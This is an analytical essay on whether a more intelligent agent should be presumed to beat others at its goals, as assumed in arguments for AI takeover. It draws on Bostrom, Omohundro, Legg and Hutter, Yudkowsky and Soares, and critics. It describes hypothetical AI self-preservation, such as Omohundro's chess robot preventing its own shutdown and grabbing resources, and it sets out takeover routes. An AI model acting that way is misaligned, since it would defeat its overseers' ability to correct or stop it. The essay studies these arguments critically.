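# Should We Assume by Default That a Smarter Agent Will Beat Others at Its Goals?

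## What is the claim, and what work does it do in the case for losing control?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently take control of civilisation away from humans. In one of the best-known arguments for taking this risk seriously, AI systems far more intelligent than any person pursue goals that conflict with human goals, and they achieve their goals while people fail to achieve theirs.

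That last step rests on a general expectation about contests, which we can call the smarter-wins presumption: without specific reasons to think otherwise, one should expect a more intelligent agent to achieve its goals over less intelligent ones. This is a starting point and not a law, so someone who knows of a handful of cases in which the smarter agent lost can still hold it and apply it to a new contest.

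### The terms

An agent is a system, such as a person, that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A language model that only completes text hardly qualifies, but Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a developer can put the model inside a larger program. The user supplies an objective, the model writes a plan, and the program carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in. A system needs very little consistency in its preferences to meet this definition. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart use a similar definition in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* and count humans as agents, even though human preferences often contradict each other.

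An agent's final goals are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help it achieve its final goals. For someone saving up for an operation, health is the final goal and money is an instrumental one.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Neither definition includes money, weapons, legal authority or friends.

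Two agents share an environment when what one achieves depends on what the other does, often because they draw on the same resources, as when two firms bid for the same power plant. Without a shared environment, the smarter agent has no contest to win, because each agent can do as well as its own abilities allow.

"Power" can mean the ability to bring about outcomes (power to) or the ability to determine what other agents do or get (power over). A system that can design vaccines has power to do something valuable but may have no power over anybody. The distinction matters because much of the formal work on power-seeking AI concerns power to. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this complaint about the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues. They understand power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could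 seek that kind of power in order to save the whales.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in hand, the case for losing control looks like this:

1. People build superintelligent agents.
2. Some of these agents have final goals that conflict with human goals.
3. These agents have instrumental reasons to gain resources and to keep people from stopping them.
4. They succeed.
5. Humans lose control.

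Published versions of the argument are longer. Joe Carlsmith's, which Thorstad reproduces, has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises are that (1) building powerful agentic systems becomes possible and affordable, (2) there are strong incentives to build them, (3) aligned systems (roughly, systems with the goals people want them to have) are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, (4) some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways, (5) the problem scales to the full disempowerment of humanity, and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. The presumption that the smarter agent wins is implicit in the fifth premise.

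Authors most often leave premise 4 undefended. Tarsney, for instance, devotes his paper to whether power is useful for most final goals. He mentions in a single sentence, as something one might think, that a superhuman agent would probably succeed in getting power, and he says openly that he is not defending the whole argument. This is reasonable for one paper, but if every paper does the same, a reader can finish a large part of the literature with firm views about what AI agents would want and no argument about whether they would get it.

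Grace and her co-authors at AI Impacts offer some support for premise 4 by describing two routes. On the fast one, a single system invents technology or strategy so powerful that it can destroy humanity quickly. On the slow one, AI systems gradually accumulate resources, because their greater intelligence makes resources more available to them than to people. But Grace and her co-authors then object that the argument assumes a difference in intelligence eventually outweighs any difference in other starting resources, and they write, "We don't know why this would be the case." Grace gives the same reason for the slow route in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where she also says that someone may already have filled the gaps she lists.

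The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports a similar pattern outside the academic literature. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, he observes that many people in the AI industry accept that superintelligent AI is coming and that it will become powerful, but argue about whether its goals will be good. Lee thinks they have accepted the weakest of these three claims.

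Premise 4 can still be defended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give reasons for it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they point out that an AI system can copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than a person and work without breaks. These are good points, but they are about specific advantages, so anyone who relies on them is arguing for premise 4 rather than presuming that the smarter agent wins. If the advantages are large enough, premise 4 may be true even if that presumption is worthless as a general rule.

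Premise 5 does not follow automatically from premise 4, because an agent can succeed at a great deal without humans losing control of anything. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales asks what would have to hold for AI empowerment to lead to human disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three forms of disempowerment that he distinguishes. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the power to get the things they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in settling humanity's future, which could happen even if people are comfortable and nobody orders them about.

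*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of regaining it. An AI system that takes over train scheduling, or even the running of most companies, does not permanently disempower people as long as they can still revise the arrangement. For the argument to establish a loss this severe, "they succeed" in premise 4 must mean that the agents win so thoroughly, against everyone who objects, that nobody can reverse the result.

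### Where the premises about goals come from

Support for premise 2 usually begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His examples are a system whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. The thesis has small exceptions, since a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

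If the thesis is true, we can't assume that anything smart enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at finding means to an end. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about pleasure and pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he will always choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on a Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning.

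But the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a system any particular goal would be easy in practice. Premise 2 therefore needs further support, such as evidence that developers find it hard to give a system the goals they intend.

Premise 3 goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro defined "drives" as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and listed those he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He expected such systems to try to improve themselves, make their goals explicit and act like rational economic agents, protect those goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption, protect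 themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, uses the example of a robot that values only playing chess. Omohundro reasons that the robot can play no more games once someone turns it off, so it will rate any action that allows the shutdown very low and will act to prevent it. It will also try to take more computing power and energy, because these mean more or better chess. It does all this because it wants to play chess and is intelligent enough to see what that requires, even though nobody programmed it to want to survive or to steal.

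Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis: certain things would raise an agent's chances of realising its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list overlaps with Omohundro's and includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People do not have an urge to file tax returns, but people with very different aims file them because not filing causes trouble for nearly any aim.

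Thorstad objects to the inference that agents would pursue power because it would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even an agent that does pursue power may pursue only a moderate amount. The argument requires that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim catastrophic goal pursuit and finds no good argument for it.

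The phrase "if they succeeded" matters because even a complete rebuttal of Thorstad would establish only that the agents try, not that they succeed. Bostrom's paper has the same limit. He derives the goal of unlimited resource acquisition for a "superintelligent singleton", an agent with no significant intelligent rivals or opposition. Since this agent faces no serious opposition, its incentives cannot help to show that it would overcome any. Bostrom says that for agents that face competitors of similar power, or are unsure whether they do, strategic considerations complicate the analysis in ways nobody yet fully understands. When he discusses humans, he says that his pi-calculating agent has reason to eliminate threats to itself "if possible", and Premise 4 is the claim that it is possible.

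### Four meanings of "default"

Writers on all sides say that AI systems would seek power, or that humanity would lose, "by default", but they use the phrase in at least four senses.

"By default" can describe what happens if nobody intervenes. Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" has this sense, as does the assumption at AI Impacts that nobody takes further special action to reduce the risk. Grace and her co-authors assume inaction because the argument is supposed to inform decisions about whether to act, though they do not think inaction is likely.

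"Default" can also refer to a probability that someone assigns before looking at the details of the case. Tarsney makes this precise by representing an agent's final goals as a randomly drawn utility function $u$, which gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. To represent ignorance, he assumes that $u$ and $u \circ \sigma$ are equally likely for any reshuffling $\sigma$ of the outcomes, so that no outcome gets special treatment, and that no region of possible utility functions has probability zero. An instrumental goal is convergent, roughly, if an agent with randomly drawn final goals would more likely than not have reason to pursue it.

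"Default" can also mean the position that stands until somebody rebuts it, as a defendant's innocence does in a criminal court. A default in this sense determines who has to give reasons (the burden of proof). It need not be probable, since a court presumes innocence even if most defendants turn out to be guilty.

Finally, the default in statistics is the null hypothesis, which is usually that there is no effect. A researcher keeps it unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. Someone testing whether stronger AI systems negotiate better deals than weaker ones would normally start from the hypothesis that strength makes no difference, which is close to the opposite of presuming that the smarter agent wins. If a small experiment fails to reject the null, that is weak evidence for it, since the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

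These meanings are easy to confuse. Suppose Anna knows only that one of two rivals for a contract is smarter, and she reasonably gives that one a 60 percent chance of winning. Then she reads about superintelligence and reasons that the smarter side wins by default, so humanity will lose by default unless someone steps in, and anybody who doubts this has to prove her wrong. She has made three different claims that sound alike. Her 60 percent was an estimate for someone with no other information, but she has plenty of information about humanity. People own the power stations, command the armies and can use AI systems themselves, while the AI system may be able to copy itself a million times. Taking all this into account could move her estimate a long way in either direction. "Unless someone steps in" is a claim about causes, which she has not investigated, and a 60 percent chance doesn't determine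 who has the burden of proof.

Published writers also use "default" in different senses. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which calls existential catastrophe "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. Gallow tests this idea with an agent whose desires are randomly selected, so he is using the ignorance sense. Yudkowsky and Soares also call loss of control the default outcome, but they spend the last part of their book on how humanity could avoid it by stopping in time, so they mostly mean what happens if nobody intervenes.

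### Who holds the presumption

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strong form of the claim. They are as confident that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as they are that Stockfish, a leading chess program, would beat any human player. They extend the prediction to an AI system at the level of a "moderately genius human".

Bostrom hedges his claim in a passage from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces. He writes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future and that the outcome "could easily" be extinction. He relies on three things, one of which is a decisive strategic advantage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell hedges differently. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, but he presents control as a problem that better-designed machines could solve.

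Thorstad is also a critic, but he objects to the argument as a whole, and his objection comes before the question of winning. Lee rejects premise 4 directly, arguing that a rogue AI system would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and that people could ask other AI systems for help against it.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and depends only loosely on intelligence. He therefore rejects the picture of a single AI system outthinking the world, but he doesn't predict that humans will remain dominant. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition.

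## Is it true by definition that a more intelligent agent achieves more?

Some writers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. If they are right, the smarter-wins presumption may look true by definition, just as a faster runner by definition covers more ground per minute. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) worked out the most precise version of this definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions from psychologists and noticed that many describe an individual coping successfully with an environment it does not fully know in advance. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

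They then turned the sentence into a formula, which makes it possible to check how much really follows from the definition.

### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and gets a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but an agent that notices a bias in the coins should switch. Formally, the agent is a rule that chooses the next action based on the history of the interaction.

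The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that $\pi$ would earn in $\mu$ on average. The rewards determine the agent's goal in each environment. For example, an agent might earn reward for winning a game in one environment and for solving a puzzle in another.

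$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no short program. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every additional bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

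Legg and Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 to come next, even though a polynomial exists that fits all four numbers and continues with 58. Under the simplicity weights, agents that expect simple patterns do well on average.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave building a practical test for later. No computer can run AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score.

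### From a higher total to a particular contest

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with a weight of 0.7 and a market with a weight of 0.3, and two agents with these expected rewards:

| Agent | Maze (weight 0.7) | Market (weight 0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 |

A's total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and B's is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. A is therefore more intelligent, but B earns four times as much in the market.

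Legg and Hutter give a real example of this. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played chess extremely well but could do nothing else, so its universal intelligence is very low. They compare it with a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well after which observations. The learner is more intelligent by their measure because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments, even though it would presumably never beat Deep Blue at chess.

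A defender of the presumption can fairly reply that it is only a starting expectation, for someone who doesn't know which environment the agents will face. If the weights express how likely each environment is, A has the higher expected reward and a 70 percent chance of doing better than B. But the agent with the higher expected reward isn't always more likely to do better. Suppose the maze has a weight of only 0.4, A scores 1.0 there and 0.4 in the market, and B scores 0.2 and 0.5. A's total is 0.64 and B's is 0.38, so A is much more intelligent. Yet B will probably do better, because there is a 60 percent chance that they face the market.

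These examples also leave out the opponent, since each agent faces its environment alone. Legg and Hutter consider it a merit of their measure that an agent's score does not depend on how other agents perform. To represent a fight between A and B, we have to make B part of A's environment and A part of B's. The set $E$ includes such environments, but a program that describes a fight against B generally has to contain a description of B. If that description takes a million bits, the fight has a weight of roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ and hardly affects A's total. In principle, then, an agent could have very high universal intelligence and still be hopeless against complicated opponents, which presumably include human beings.

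Legg and Hutter themselves distinguish intelligence from success in a particular case. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. Any intelligent player will be saying yes every time by the thirteenth round. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round, and the player doesn't know this. A less intelligent player who never spotted the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew. So a less intelligent agent can win when the outcome depends on something neither agent knows.

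If one agent did at least as well as its rival in every environment, and better in some, it wouldn't matter which environment they were in. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no agent has this kind of lead over another across all computable environments. If agent A does better than agent B in some environment, there must be a history after which the two would act differently. We can then construct an environment that plays out this history, gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that does what B would do next, and gives nothing to an agent that does anything else. B does better than A in this environment, so A doesn't do at least as well as B in all of them.

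The theorem means that we can't derive a winner from the concept of intelligence alone, without knowing something about the environment. It gives us no reason to expect the less intelligent agent to win any contest we care about, because nobody built the real world to reward B's choices.

### The ranking depends on the weights

In the table above, A scores higher than B only if the maze's weight is above 0.6. If we swap the two weights, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.71.

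In the full formula, the weights depend on the choice of reference machine, the idealised general-purpose computer (a universal Turing machine) that runs the programs. The choice matters because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

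Eight years later Hutter was less optimistic. He and Leike concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine. They also proved that AIXI, the best possible agent on its own machine, scores almost zero on some other machine where the best agents score almost 1. This is because a reference machine can put nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever.

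Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, so one could try to save the measure by requiring a natural machine, but at the time nobody had managed to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller had tried to derive an answer from how easily machines can simulate each other, but the equations had no solution. One could also require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

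When one agent is better at almost everything people care about, this problem matters little in practice, because any sensible weighting will rank that agent higher. It matters more when two agents have different strengths, as A and B do. We then have to decide which environments count before we can say who is smarter, and if we choose the ones that resemble the coming contest, calling one agent smarter already amounts to predicting that it will win.

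In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the simplicity weights. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the real one, and they note that simplicity and complexity exist side by side throughout nature and society. They add that a weighted average is only one reasonable way to evaluate choices under uncertainty. Another is maximin, which picks the choice with the best worst-case outcome. A third is minimax regret, which picks the choice whose largest possible shortfall from the best available one is smallest. Decision theory does not rank any of these criteria as more intelligent than the others.

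B does better than A on both of these criteria. B's worst score is 0.5, while A's is 0.2. B scores 0.4 less than A in the maze, but A scores 0.6 less than B in the market. So people who agree on the environments and the scores can still disagree about which agent is more intelligent.

### Politicians and physicists

Another objection is that the definition ranks the wrong people as most intelligent. In a May 2026 essay, Patel describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks these leaders are clever and competent, but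 nobody who talks about superintelligence means a more extreme version of Trump.

This is a good objection to the loose definition, but Legg and Hutter's formula can mostly avoid it. The formula treats an agent as only a rule for choosing actions, so the soldiers who obey a president, the voters and the constitution are all part of the president's environment. To compare a president with a physicist, we would have to put both through the same long series of situations, and they would command an army in very few of them. Legg and Hutter make a related point when they remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring.

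But this answer weakens the presumption. If armies, money and legal authority belong to the environment, then the definition compares agents that start from the same position. Humanity and a newly built AI system would start from very different positions, and universal intelligence scores don't measure how much that difference matters.

Patel also considers defining intelligence as skill at manipulating abstract concepts. This definition is closer to what people mean when they call a physicist brilliant, and it makes the connection between intelligence and power an empirical question. Patel thinks the connection is weak at the very top because physicists don't run the world. He adds that extreme power might correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, but he gives no figures for this comparison, so it is best read as a quip.

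In Patel's view, games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because they are designed to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Patel thinks power rests mostly on authority and trust. Trump, for example, is not the best planner on Earth, but he gets authority from the US government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel does think intelligence matters a great deal to whole societies, because its benefits spread. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire.

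He applies this to AI systems, which developers make smarter largely by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding. He doesn't think being good at these tasks is strongly correlated with power.

One reader replied under Patel's essay that intelligence could be a strong input to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk matter too. The reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. This is a good reply to the remark about physicists. If almost nobody gets near high office without being fairly clever, other traits will decide who wins among those who do, and the winners won't stand out for their intelligence even though they needed it. But the reply doesn't settle whether a large advantage in intelligence can make up for a lack of the other traits.

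The same reader also argued that if power comes from cooperation, as Patel says, AI systems may be well placed to get it, because a single system can copy itself and share what it has learned with its copies much more easily than people can share what they know. A longer reply to Patel's crosspost on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar argument. Human groups have to bring together people with different talents, since a brilliant physicist may be an idiot about social matters. An AI system trained on the right data could in principle combine a great physicist's grasp of abstractions with a successful politician's feel for people, and thousands of copies of it could work together.

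Patel had already granted that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, so he and his critics disagree less than it seems. They still differ over whether present training methods are likely to produce those skills, and over how much those skills could achieve without the presidency. The second point matters because authority is not a skill. If two politicians are equally gifted, only the one who won the election commands the army. An AI system with a politician's gifts would still have to win people's trust or find a way to do without it. No definition can settle whether it could, because that depends on the obstacles to takeover.

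### What each definition leaves open

Anyone who presumes from the start that the smarter agent will win therefore faces a dilemma. If we define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments, it is close to trivial that a more intelligent agent can be expected to achieve more, at least on average and from equal starting positions. But by this definition, we can't call an AI system more intelligent than people until we know that it is better at achieving goals in general, including goals that depend on bargaining, persuasion and judging whom to trust. Whether AI training produces this kind of intelligence is an open question, and high scores on mathematics or coding tests don't settle it.

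Dominitz and Manski doubt that a more intelligent agent will achieve more, at least on one very common type of problem. In July 2025, about 67 percent of the households in the main US labour survey responded. If 60 percent of the people who respond to a survey with that response rate answer yes to a question, the true share could be anywhere from 40 to 73 percent, because those who didn't respond might all have said no or all have said yes. A bigger survey with the same response rate would leave this range just as wide. Narrowing it requires either a different kind of data, such as administrative records, or an assumption about the people who didn't respond, and stronger assumptions are less credible. The same difficulty arises whenever someone chooses between two policies, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same people under the other policy.

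Dominitz and Manski see no indication that machine-learning systems of the current type will outperform people at these problems. Their claim covers only one type of problem and one type of system, and it doesn't imply that people would do better. Still, an agent planning to take power would face many problems of this type, such as predicting how a government would respond to a move nobody has tried. When both sides lack the relevant data, better reasoning may give only a small advantage, unless the better reasoner also finds ways to collect new kinds of data.

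If we instead define intelligence as skill at abstract reasoning, it is much easier to show that an AI system is more intelligent than people, because we can test for this skill directly. But we then need evidence that such a system would get its way over people, as we would for any other claim about what causes success. The same is true if we use Bostrom's definition, in terms of prediction and planning. Planning obviously helps, but how much it helps against an opponent with more resources is an empirical question.

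People can easily switch between these definitions without noticing. Suppose Ben reads that an AI system has outscored every living mathematician and concludes that it is more intelligent than any human. He then remembers that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and concludes that the system would achieve its goals at our expense. His first conclusion is reasonable if intelligence means skill at abstract reasoning, but his second requires it to mean a general ability to achieve goals, which the mathematics scores did not measure.

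## Can we know who will win without knowing how?

Even if no definition guarantees that the smarter agent wins, we may be able to predict that it will without knowing what it will do. Yudkowsky argued this in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, in which he imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov and "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. Whichever of them was playing, he would guess that the next move would be the one that looked best to him. But he still expects the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. For him, believing that Kasparov is the better player means giving those positions extra probability.

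In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident of that, he has to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city.

Yudkowsky can also assume that the friend has a car and that nobody is trying to stop them. If the police were closing roads to catch the friend, good driving might not be enough. Kasparov does face an opponent, but Yudkowsky can't judge the moves, so he presumably knows from Kasparov's results that Kasparov is stronger.

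### Vingean uncertainty

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being less confident about a very intelligent agent's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it.

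We can't predict every move Deep Blue will make, because if we could, we could play as well as it does by making those moves. Surprisingly, we can still predict the result, even though the result follows from the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and we give each a 5 percent chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using our probabilities. We have the same expectations about each program's next move, but we expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

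We can know who will win a chess game without knowing how because we can't work out everything that follows from the rules. When Deep Blue picks a move, that is evidence that the move is good. If the move surprises you, you should expect to lose sooner, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue, which plays at random, is probably a blunder.

Arbital notes an exception for very simple, closed domains in which we already know the best play. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a superintelligence can only draw against a careful child, because even a large gap in intelligence doesn't matter when better play can't change the result.

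### Easy and hard calls

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to superintelligence by dividing predictions into hard calls and easy calls. According to a review by Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, small differences in the world could change the answer to a hard call, such as when superintelligence will arrive or what steps it would take to defeat us. An easy call is about where things end up regardless of the path. For example, nobody can predict how each molecule in a glass of water will move, but we can predict that an ice cube in it will melt.

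Yudkowsky and Soares therefore write in the book's online resources for Part II that their takeover story is not a prediction. In another part of the supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they use the chess engine Stockfish 17 to illustrate an easy prediction. They extend the point to AI systems that steer the real world, arguing that as these systems get smarter, it becomes harder to predict what they will do but easier to predict that they will get what they are aiming for.

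This is a good answer to people who refuse to worry until somebody explains exactly how an AI system would win. You should expect to lose to Stockfish even if you can't say how. But not knowing the path doesn't make the outcome an easy call. Nobody knows how next year's football season will unfold, and the champion is hard to predict too. The ice cube is an easy call because physics implies that it will melt however the individual molecules move, and because everyone has seen ice melt. If we put the glass in a freezer, the prediction changes. To make an easy call, we need either a theory on which the path doesn't matter or a long record of similar cases, as we have for chess.

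### What a rating predicts

The World Chess Federation has rated players since 1970 with a system designed by the physicist Arpad Elo. It rests on what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, which, as *A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings* (2011) explains, gives each player a strength and uses a logistic function to turn two strengths into a probability of winning. In Elo's version, a player's expected score is

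$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where $d$ is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0, so an expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

| Rating gap $d$ | $10^{-d/400}$ | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

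Each additional 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so the odds are 10 to 1 at a gap of 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800.

nem, in *just how good are modern chess computers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives Stockfish 17 a rating of 3640. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest any human has reached. With a gap of 758 points, Carlsen would score about 1.3 points in a hundred games. This is only a rough figure, because people and chess engines mostly earn their ratings against different opponents. But the record supports the basic picture: according to nem, by 2016 almost a decade had passed since any human had won a game against a top engine.

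We can trust these ratings because every game tests them. After each one, the system adds $K(S - E)$ to a player's rating, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score and $K$ is a constant. If $K$ is 32, a player with a 400-point advantage gains about 3 points for winning and loses about 29 for losing. Someone whose rating is too high will therefore keep losing points until the predictions match the results. Over thousands of games with the same rules and starting position, this produces reliable forecasts.

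The formula also predicts results between players who have never met. Suppose Clara is 200 points above David and David is 200 points above Emma. The odds are about 3.16 to 1 in each pairing, and the formula multiplies them to give Clara odds of 10 to 1 against Emma. Chess relies on this kind of inference a good deal, since players usually face opponents of similar strength, as *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) notes.

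The inference isn't guaranteed to work in every game, and it is an empirical finding that Elo ratings work in chess. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. If they play each other equally often, they will have about the same rating, so the formula predicts an even match for every pair, although the winner of every match is certain.

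### From the chessboard to the world

A rating means something only within a pool of players who have met each other or shared opponents. Humanity and a superintelligence have never competed for control of the world, so we have no value of $d$ to put into the formula. Researchers give AI models Elo ratings in other contests. In *CodeClash* (2025), a software engineering benchmark, models compete in 15-round tournaments. But these ratings compare AI models with each other in particular arenas, so we can't use them to predict how a model would do against a government, just as we can't use Carlsen's rating to predict whether he would win an election.

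Even in chess, we may learn little from a small record. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024) tried to explain the win rates of ten players who each played 13 classical games a year in a leading tournament. None of the factors it tested was statistically significant, and the study treats this result as unreliable because it covered so few players.

We can sometimes recognise great ability without a record of contests. Arbital suggests that if we found a giant, superbly designed alien machine, we might infer that its builders were superhumanly intelligent even if we had no idea what they wanted. That seems right, and we would have good reason to expect more feats of engineering from them. But we couldn't learn from the machine how well they do against opponents trying to stop them.

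Lee thinks chess is a poor model for such a struggle because both players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. A general doesn't know everything the enemy has or plans. Smarter people can think of better experiments, but the results still surprise them, so progress often has to wait for time and resources rather than intelligence. One of his readers adds that a chess game has a definite end and that it is fairly easy to tell who is ahead during play.

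The lack of fixed rules outside chess can help either side. Kasparov's opponent isn't allowed to physically stop him from playing or change how the bishop moves, whereas people can cut off a computer's electricity or pass a new law. But a smarter agent can also find actions that nobody thought to forbid.

Lee goes further and argues that some systems are so complex that nobody, however clever, will ever fully predict or control them. His examples include living organisms, wars and elections. He finds support in the book itself, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody could have predicted the specific results of evolution, such as the peacock's tail. Yet they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA".

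A pinball machine is a simple system that can't be predicted for long. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. More precise measurements don't help much, because predicting each extra bounce requires five times the precision. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would let someone predict only about four more bounces.

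But steering doesn't require full prediction. In a discussion of chaos theory, a reader of Understanding AI quoted the writer Gwern's remark that what makes unstable systems hard to predict also makes them powerful to control. If tiny differences have large effects, a tiny push in the right place can achieve a lot. A pinball player doesn't need to know where the ball will be after 12 bounces, because she can watch it and use the flippers when it comes down. Similarly, Yudkowsky's friend can drive around a traffic jam he didn't foresee.

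This point shows that even if nobody can predict a system, somebody may still be able to steer it. It doesn't show that a superintelligence could steer a war or an election, because steering by correction requires frequent, accurate observations and some means of acting on them. Opponents can also intervene, so if a small push can swing an election, the other party may be able to swing it back.

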